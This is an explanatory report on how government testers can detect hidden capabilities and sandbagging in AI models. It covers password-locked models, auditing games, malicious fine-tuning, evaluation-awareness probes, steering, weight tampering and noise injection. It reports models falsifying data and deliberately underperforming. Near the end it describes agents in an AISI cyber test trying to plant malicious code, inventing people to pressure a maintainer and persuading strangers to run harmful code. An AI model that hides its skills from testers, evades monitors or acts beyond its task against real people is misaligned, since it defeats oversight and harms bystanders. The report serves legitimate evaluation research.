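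GPT-6 Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, reports AISI's estimate that the model could solve maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes, and gives a similar estimate of its own. As recently as April 2026, its authors had not expected models to reach that level until the end of the decade. METR's finding about clues is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025, because a more capable model needs written reasoning for fewer tasks and may not need any to choose to give a wrong answer.

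The cause of these changes is disputed. GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which run internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before writing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent alarmed them more than the effect on GPT-6 Astra, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design does not explain why the model controls its reasoning better, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. Outsiders cannot yet check either claim, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

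Testers can reduce their dependence on the reasoning by reading it alongside the model's actions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's actions alone were more revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Testers can also exclude the runs in which a model mentioned a test and check whether the result holds. In simulated coding work at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57 per cent fewer after OpenAI excluded such runs. Test awareness that the models wrote down therefore does not explain the improvement, although unwritten awareness still could.

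Sometimes the reasoning makes a good result less convincing. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning about being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was so often aware of being evaluated and Apollo had so little time.

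METR drew a similar lesson from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was easy to see. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR wrote, it could become more concerned, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It does not think an ordinary pre-release evaluation can establish whether they have, since that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

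## What does the right to fine-tune add?

A tester who cannot tell from a model's reasoning whether it held back can train the model to do the task and see whether its score rises. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can overcome a refusal, a bad habit or deliberate underperformance even if the tester does not know which of them caused the failure. However, training can also teach the model a new ability, so a higher score alone does not show whether the model could already do the task.

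### Forms of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester supplies prompts and good answers, called demonstrations. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely, usually over many passes through the examples. In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards the model's successful attempts, so the tester needs no demonstrations.

A government tester could get these methods in several forms, which ask different things of the developer.

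| Form | What the tester supplies | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered commercial service | Demonstrations | The service that customers use, with its checks on the training data |
| Unfiltered service | Demonstrations, including dangerous ones | The same service without the checks, and a way to run the trained model without classifiers |
| Reinforcement learning on the tester's own tasks | Tasks and a grader | Computing power for thousands of attempts, and a link between the tester's grader and the training system |
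| Custom objective | A formula for what the training should reward or penalise | Raw scores and gradients, and permission to run the tester's code next to the weights |

The filtered service is the easiest to provide but the least useful for testing dangerous skills. A government tester's examples of working exploits look just like an attacker's, so a good filter would reject them. Filters have let attacks through, though. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) recreated eight published attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, including one in which 1 per cent of the training data was harmful, then had AI agents inspect training jobs and rate their risk from 0 to 10. Screening like this would make developers' services safer for the public but even less useful to government testers, unless developers exempt the testers from the checks.

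Reinforcement learning suits tasks where good answers are hard to write but a program can check the result, for example by testing whether an exploit gave access to a locked machine. However, it may put the tester's private tasks on the developer's computers. A custom objective lets a tester train on something other than whole answers, for example by training one model to match another's token probabilities.

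There is no published case of a government tester fine-tuning a closed model, so the best evidence on what fine-tuning reveals comes from experiments with open models.

### Models that need a password

Researchers need a model whose hidden capabilities they already know to test whether a method uncovers them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, which distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt that supplies the capability itself is not reasonable, so a model that translates French words only when given a French dictionary does not possess that capability. A capability is hidden from a tester who does not know a prompt that brings it out.

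The researchers trained each model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. They split the problems for each task into separate sets for training the weak model (10 per cent), adding the password lock to the strong model (40 per cent), trying to remove it (30 per cent) and measuring the result (20 per cent).

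On tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one contains less information and is easier to memorise. The unlocked model was still much worse at explaining mistakes in code than it was with the password.

Poor demonstrations gave much weaker results. When the demonstrations came from an older model, Llama 7B, the locked models learned to do better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 safety tests of Claude 3, because the company had trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A government tester has the same problem whenever the model under test may be better at the task than anyone who could write the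 demonstrations.

Training on problems from one area of mathematics also unlocked the other areas, and unlocking often spread between subjects even when each had its own password. Training on tasks the researchers had never locked unlocked much less. A tester therefore cannot count on uncovering a dangerous skill by training the model on harmless tasks it already performs at full ability.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations. In one version, the model made 640 attempts, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model that almost never answered correctly, which left almost nothing to reward. If a model succeeded once in a thousand attempts, more than half of the 640-attempt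 rounds would contain no success.

Every model in these experiments had a hidden skill, so the results don't show how often the same training would raise the score of a model without one. The locks may also have been unusually easy to open. In a small test with models locked from the beginning of their training, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount.

Researchers have since built password locks that are harder to break. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a model whose internal representations and answers both change when the password is absent. It also describes a method that takes less compute than training. The tester writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which recovers part of the hidden skill.

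### AISI's auditing games

A real tester does not know whether a model is hiding anything. AISI recreated this uncertainty with Anthropic and the safety research group FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes their contest, in which a "red team" prepared five models and a "blue team" had to work out which of them underperformed on purpose.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, hid skills behind passwords. For Cedar, the red team used a custom objective to train a large model to match a smaller one's full token probabilities, so that Cedar's mistakes looked like the smaller model's genuine ones. The other three models hid nothing, but the red team had given them features likely to arouse suspicion. For comparison, the blue team also had a small model it knew to be honest.

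In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be hiding something.

| Model | What the red team had done | Before training was allowed | After | Right in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid skills on many tasks | 25% | 96% | Yes |
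| Oak | Hid skills only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% | No |
| Baobab | Hid nothing; added double negatives | 92% | 92% | No |
| Maple | Hid nothing; added switches between languages | 91% | 49% | Yes |
| Yew | Hid nothing; padded a small model to look larger | 95% | 95% | No |

The blue team correctly classified one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. The rules rewarded confident answers, so its stated probabilities were probably somewhat exaggerated, but it badly misjudged Cedar. Before it could train the models, it wrote that Cedar was the only one fit for release.

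Prompting caused most of the early mistakes. The blue team tried example answers and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for suspicious jumps in a model's score. But some honest models gained more from new prompts than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. Reading transcripts also misled the blue team, which suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had failed. Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing.

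Access to the models' internals gave better evidence. The blue team trained probes to detect deception, using simple classifiers that read activations. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to the double negatives that the red team had taught Baobab and Oak. The blue team could not tell how far to trust the probes and relied on them very little.

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on one correct answer by Claude Opus 4 for each test the team reached. This brought out Cedar's hidden skills, and the gain on each test roughly matched how far Cedar had been underperforming on it. The blue team ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking exercises. Researchers who did so after the game raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, a gain that would probably have exposed Oak.

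Training on a different task from the one in the test was less reliable. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks barely improved its hacking. If a model hides only its dangerous skills, the tester may need to train it on demonstrations of those skills, which a filtered commercial service is meant to reject.

The other was training the models to stop refusing. According to Taylor and colleagues, this had unlocked password-protected skills in the earlier experiments of *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). In AISI's game it unlocked no hidden skills, and scores on most tests fell. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the training worked in the earlier experiments because its examples were closer to the tests. A helpful-only version might therefore still hide skills, depending on how the developer made it.

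Training also caused false alarms. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the honest comparison model gained as much on one group of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the tasks being tested and use the resulting score, whether or not the model was holding back. This is good advice for estimating capability, but a government would also want to know whether a model was deceiving its testers, and a higher score after training cannot establish that.

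The results come from one blue team and two sandbagging models, which the red team made from the same original by training them directly to underperform. A model that holds back for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. It might also resist training. During reinforcement learning, it could fail so consistently that there is no good attempt to reward, or perform well only when it recognises that it is being trained.

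### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

An attacker with a model's weights could bring out its hidden skills and also train it to gain new ones. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how capable an attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They then trained a near-final checkpoint as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system.

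The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its score on general science questions. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Some of this training material was laboratory procedures with mistakes inserted by another model.

Training raised biology scores substantially on some tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3, OpenAI's best closed model in the study, on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, it performed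 about as well as o3 on average.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. A tester with a helpful-only version and a good browser might have found much of that improvement without the right to fine-tune, although OpenAI had also trained the model to browse more effectively.

For cyber skills, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. They used a separate set to decide when to stop training and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised the score on those slightly, but the gain could be due to chance. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which uses the release version, reports that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help.

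There were no refusals to remove in this case, since the original model never refused these tasks. Wallace and colleagues found that it mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four points. They also estimated what an attacker could gain by repeating attempts, using the formula

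success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate for one attempt and α allows for repeated attempts failing in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. Fitting this curve to the results, they calculated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many while searching public code for flaws, but would have trouble doing so unnoticed on someone else's network.

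The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models. They had not given those other models the same training, so the comparison probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do. The cyber training included no previously unknown flaws in real software, the agent tools were simple, and the researchers did not retrain the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

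OpenAI did all the training itself. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft and unpublished details, and had a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent. The unpublished details also covered tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a closed model. A developer can therefore run such tests on its closed models and show outsiders the results. However, reviewing the method differs from choosing the training data and running the training. Only SecureBio is known to have tested the trained gpt-oss as well.

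By 2026, testing open models under malicious fine-tuning had become a standard recommendation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing these models' worst-case risk requires such tests, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the tests a necessary step before release.

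### Uncovering a skill or teaching it

In AISI's game, training on one demonstration of a tic-tac-toe win raised most models' scores to nearly 100 per cent. The opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win every time by repeating the demonstration. This is an extreme example of how training can teach the answers to a test.

As with prompts, testers can guard against this by keeping separate tasks for scoring, as Greenblatt and colleagues and OpenAI did. The scoring tasks have to differ enough from the training tasks, because two separate hacking challenges built around the same flaw would share an answer. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same principle to biology models by checking whether what they learn in malicious fine-tuning carries over to unseen genetic sequences.

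A tester also needs a third set of tasks for deciding when to stop training. The AISI blue team saved the model at several points and chose the version that improved most on the test itself. This inflates the score a little, because some versions do well by luck. Suppose ten versions each have an expected score of 50 per cent on a 100-question test. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 58 per cent on average. In practice the versions share many errors, so the bias would be smaller.

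Testing a model on tasks separate from its training examples shows that it has not just memorised answers, but it may still have learned the skill during training. The amount of training needed helps show whether it did. If one demonstration raises the score on new problems by 30 points and hundreds more add little, the model probably had most of the skill already, since one example contains too little information to teach it. A steady rise over thousands of examples makes it more likely that the model is learning. The evidence is less clear for small gains. Oak's hacking score rose by only 13 points with its password but by about 35 after training on one demonstration, so even a single example may have taught it something, such as how to use the tools.

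Whether the difference matters depends on the attacker. A thief who has the weights benefits equally from a hidden skill and one that a day's training can add. The cost of the training matters instead. A report that a model went "from 0 to 35 per cent after one demonstration" describes a dangerous gain that attackers could reproduce much more easily than the same gain after $1 million of training.

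The score after training overstates the risk from people who can only use the finished product, because they cannot change the weights. The risk from customers with access to a fine-tuning service falls somewhere between the risk from ordinary users and the risk from someone who steals the weights, depending on how well the service screens training jobs. A government that used only the score before training could underestimate the danger from theft.

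### Fitting training into a short test period

Most government testers could not make a full attempt like OpenAI's. Even $1 million, the low end of the range OpenAI assumed, would be a tenth of the US centre's annual budget. AISI's blue team had 80 person-hours for training and did not get to every model and test, even though the models were open and much smaller than the leading closed ones.

Training on a few demonstrations is more realistic. A tester with a week could run the ordinary tests, pick the dangerous tasks the model failed, and train only on those. The tester would need to prepare a few demonstrations and a separate set of problems for each kind of task before the model arrived. The developer would also have to set up the unfiltered service in advance.

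This approach does not suit some models and tasks. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a reasoning model on another model's answers can disrupt its own reasoning. Its score might then fall, or rise less than it should. For open-ended work such as research, people may be unable to write a perfect demonstration, and reinforcement learning needs a grader that reliably recognises good work.

A score that stays low after training is stronger evidence of inability than a low score from prompting alone, but only if the training worked. Testers could check this by making a password-locked copy of the model, which shows a chosen harmless skill only when given a password, and seeing whether their training method recovers the skill without it. If the method fails, then its failure to bring out a dangerous skill is weak evidence that the model lacks that skill. If it succeeds, the method works on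 at least a simple lock, but it could still miss skills hidden in other ways.

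## What do token probabilities, activations and weights add?

Reading token probabilities and activations leaves the model unchanged, unlike fine-tuning. Access to the weights also lets the tester alter the network directly. Almost all the published evidence on what these kinds of access reveal comes from open models, as it does for fine-tuning.

### Token probabilities

A model's probability for each token depends on the text before it, so the chance of one particular answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

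P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Multiplying token probabilities soon produces tiny numbers, so interfaces usually report the natural logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, which the tester can add instead.

Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a model is to give a certain dangerous answer, six tokens long. The model assigns the tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.05, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. If customers sent a million similar requests, about ten would get the dangerous answer. A tester who could only sample answers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, while a tester with token probabilities could calculate its likelihood in a single run.

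To use this method, the tester must already know the answer and be able to have the model score it. An interface that returns probabilities only for text the model chose itself, or only for the few most likely tokens, will rarely show an answer this unlikely. The result also covers only one wording, and other wordings may be equally harmful, so the total chance of harm is higher. But many products discard very unlikely tokens before choosing one. If the product discarded the first token in the example, which had a 2 per cent chance, it would never give this answer. The tester therefore also needs the developer's sampling settings.

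Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities also make ordinary test scores more precise. If a model gives the correct letter in a multiple-choice question a probability of 40 per cent, the tester can read that figure directly. Sampling the answer 100 times instead would give a 95 per cent range of about 30 to 50 per cent.

Token probabilities help much less when a model reasons at length before answering. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every reasoning text that could lead to it, and each text is extremely unlikely. A text of 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 per token has a probability of about 1 in 10^97. The tester can sample some reasoning texts and read the answer's probability after each one, but this helps little if the reasoning has already determined the answer.

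In agent tasks, the model's next step also depends on how other computers reply, and a working exploit can take countless forms, so the tester has to run the task to see whether the model succeeds. Token probabilities therefore save the least work in long cyber tests, where each run is expensive.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. AISI's blue team used probes to look for deception, and researchers can also train them to detect whether the model represents its situation as a test.

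*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a common way to build a probe. The researchers gave a model pairs of prompts, one placing it in a test and the other in ordinary use, and averaged the activations for each type. The difference between the averages is a "direction", a list with one number for each activation. To score a new prompt, the researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. A higher total means the prompt looks more like a test.

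They built 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets. They compared the probes with random directions and with simple clues such as prompt length, because a probe that only detects long prompts would fail elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same method on other open models.

These probes learn from labels that record whether a prompt is a test, not whether the model recognised it as one. A model can mistake a test for an ordinary request, or the reverse. Remarks in the model's reasoning are not dependable labels either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for two Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent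 of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted less often, at a rate of 2.3 per cent compared with 11.0 per cent, so a tester who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

Donnelly and colleagues, with funding from AISI, built a model that could provide better labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they suspect a test. They then trained Qwen to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The sign therefore marks each prompt where the model suspected a test but did not say so in its reasoning.

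The team tried three kinds of detector: probes, the Jacobian Lens and activation oracles. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into words the model is inclined to use, and activation oracles are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The team built all the detectors from the original Qwen, so they contained no information about the sign. The table shows how well the best detector of each kind did just before the model began to reason. Each score is an AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random prompt that produced the sign above a random one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

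| Detector | Users' real chats | Reasoning questions | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

(EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness.)

Even at a median of 0.72, a detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose a model suspects a test in 15 of 100 prompts. If the detector's scores follow the usual bell curves, a threshold low enough to catch 12 of the 15 would also flag about 44 of the other 85, so almost four in five alarms would be false.

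The true performance is probably worse, because the team chose the best of ten probes, 22 lens readings and 18 oracle readings after seeing the results. The scores for reasoning questions are also suspect, because those prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make". That word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97, so a detector could do well by recognising the format. One of the weaker probes used pairs of prompts from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It did worse than guessing on users' chats, although this does not show how well it works on Claude.

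The sign is also an imperfect label. The model used it for almost every exam-style question but seldom for harmful requests. It rarely used the sign in agent tasks, even when told they were tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy in several respects because the model relied on conspicuous clues, but the detectors were still unreliable. AISI's deception probes had a similar problem in the auditing games, where harmless double negatives triggered them.

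### Steering

Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour. While the model runs, the tester adds the direction to the activations to push the model towards treating the prompt as a test, or subtracts it to push the other way. Donnelly and colleagues steered their model both ways. For comparison, they also tried adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the interaction was not an evaluation. The table shows how often the model produced the sign.

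| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "deployment" | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Questions based on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Users' real chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
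| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Steering towards deployment nearly eliminated the sign where it was already rare, but reduced it much less on obvious exam questions. The sentence in the prompt worked everywhere, and testers can try it with ordinary queries. The sentence might fail on a more suspicious model, whereas steering does not depend on the model accepting a claim.

The direction that worked best for steering was no better than chance at detection, with a median AUC of 0.49. A tester therefore cannot assume that a direction that changes a behaviour can also be used to detect it.

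A government tester could run a dangerous-capability test twice, once normally and once while steering the model's activations towards "deployment". If the score rose sharply, the model may have been holding back because it suspected a test. The tester would also steer in random directions at the same strength, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. A fall in the score would be harder to interpret, because strong steering can damage a model's general performance, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns. In that study, steering towards "test" made models mention tests more often, but the largest increase in a judge's score was about 0.7 for a small Olmo3 model and 0.2 for a larger one. The right steering strength may therefore differ between models.

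Researchers also disagree about how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that steering this awareness shifted safety-relevant behaviour, in different directions for different models. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added or removed remarks about tests in models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. The two studies intervened in different places, and a model may still be aware of a test after a remark about it is removed.

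### Tampering with the weights

With the weights, a tester can change the model in ways a customer cannot. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether such changes also help predict what people could get from a model through queries alone. They compared the approach to designing a building for much heavier loads than it will carry.

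The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tried to remove its knowledge of potentially dangerous biology with eight "unlearning" methods. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one published version, for a total of 65. They attacked every version in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six changed the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights, or fine-tuning it on harmless text or biology papers.

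The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25 per cent. For each method, the table uses the version that best combined removing biology knowledge with keeping other skills.

| Version | Before attack | After best input-only attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
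| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only query the second model would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. Fine-tuning recovered most of it within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The model in the last row was the most resistant to this, but unlearning had badly damaged its ability to write fluently.

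On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input-only attack. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an input-only attack that AISI had kept secret from the other researchers on 60 versions. Tampering therefore usually gave an upper estimate of what input-only attacks could extract, though not a guaranteed one. On the original model, which had not been trained to forget anything, an input-only attack did better than any tampering.

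Tampering also improved predictions somewhat. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the worst result of input-only attacks, including tampering raised the correlation between the predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The predictions then explained about 69 per cent of the variation in results, up from 59 per cent.

These figures are less solid than they look, because the 65 versions came from one small model and mostly from eight training runs. The researchers also tested nine models that differed in how they handled harmful requests, including one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input-only attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether tampering predicted which models were easier to attack with prompts. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which makes it easier to repeat such tests on other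 models.

If fine-tuning a closed model recovers nothing, prompts probably won't either. But if fine-tuning recovers a lot, the result may greatly overstate what prompts could extract. For the second model in the table, the tampering score was more than twice the best score from any prompt.

### Adding noise to expose sandbagging

Random damage to a network should make it worse at a task, so if the model improves, the damage may have disrupted something that was holding it back. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They added random numbers to the weights in 100 steps of increasing size, using five different random patterns, and measured the model's score each time. The improvement ratio is the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

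For models that were not sandbagging, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. It can exceed 1 even for these models because the researchers took the best of many results, some of which were lucky. For models they had told to do badly, the ratio ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3. A simple classifier based on the ratio distinguished sandbagging from honest models with 96.2 per cent accuracy.

In the most realistic experiment, Mistral Large was told to do its best on maths problems, but it came across a developer's note saying that a model that did too well would not be deployed. It solved 66.6 per cent of 30 problems, while two versions with added noise solved all 30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million.

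AISI's team got much weaker results when it tried the method after its auditing games. Taylor and colleagues report an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where their models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but the ranges overlapped too much for a tester to rely on the ratio for any single task. When the team simply told models to do badly, the ratio was about 2.

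The way a model underperforms may explain the gap. To reach a ratio of 10.3, at least one of Tice and colleagues' models must have scored 10 per cent on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores that low is choosing wrong answers on purpose, and a small disturbance can disrupt this behaviour. AISI's red team had trained Cedar to reproduce a weaker model's ordinary mistakes, which may be harder to disrupt. A password lock alone doesn't explain the gap, since Tice and colleagues also tested two password-locked models and got ratios of 5.0 and 3.1.

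The method needs no demonstrations and no knowledge of the task's answers beyond what scoring requires. The tester doesn't have to see the weights, because the developer could add the noise and return the scores. But the method takes many runs. One attempt at each of the 500 combinations of noise would cost $84,000 at $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network. Tice and colleagues caution that harder tasks may depend on more fragile skills, which the noise could destroy before it exposed any sandbagging.

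### Are queries enough?

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue for deeper access partly because testers cannot try every input. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Gradient-guided searches find attacks that people would almost never think of, including strings that look like gibberish.

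Casper and colleagues also give an example of how internals could help show that a problem is absent. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Using queries alone, the tester can only collect examples in which it doesn't, but access to activations lets the tester check whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from them. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics.

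The weak point in this argument is the classifier. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, the model must have represented its suspicion of a test somewhere by the time it wrote the sign, but the detectors often missed it. A failed search may therefore only mean that the tools are poor. Tools can also point to a problem that does not exist. Taylor and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, on an ordinary Llama model. The model had refused nothing, but the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, which a tester could have mistaken for evidence of sandbagging.

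Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare query-only testing to doing biology without a microscope, and say it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. That last description is unfair to capability tests, which measure what a model does when it attacks a network or answers a laboratory question. The microscope comparison is better, but today's tools for examining a model's internals are still imprecise. A suspicious probe result is a good reason to test further, but a clean one adds little reassurance. Fine-tuning has a better record because, when it works, it produces an answer that the tester can check.

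Most attackers have only queries, so a tester with only queries sees the product as they do. This is another objection to deeper access, and a fair one for safeguard tests, but it does not cover a thief who has the weights or a customer who can fine-tune the model. Attackers who can only send text can also use jailbreaks developed on other models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open models. A tester without gradients for the closed model can do the same, but searching the model itself would be more direct.

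Developers also have a reason to withhold even token probabilities. A model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of numbers. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of that list, which is the width of the network. Charnock and colleagues, who cite work by Carlini and colleagues (2024) on recovering such design details, warn that activations and gradients could reveal more, in some cases even the weights. The width is mainly useful to competitors, so protecting it is a weak reason to refuse token probabilities to a government tester bound to secrecy. The risk of exposing the weights is a much better reason for caution about deeper access.

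## How can deeper access be given safely, and who can require it?

Nobody can recall stolen weights, and a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards. Most kinds of deeper access don't give the tester the weights, but they carry other risks.

Secrets can leak through people as well as through files. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A malicious tester with a helpful-only version could use it for a real cyberattack, and so could anyone who stole the tester's password. Testers who can fine-tune a model or study its classifiers learn how to get past its protections, so their notes are valuable to criminals. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports during their 2025 collaboration, and a leaked report could have helped an attacker until OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities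 it described. Guarding against these risks takes up the developer's staff time, and some of those staff may have no experience of such work.

The test itself can also do harm, as AISI found in July 2026.

### When a test reaches real people

To compare an established simulated network with a new one, AISI ran seven models on the two networks, for a total of 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately made the test permissive. It gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

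In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to persuade strangers to run harmful code, and one left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because alert people stopped the attempts and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

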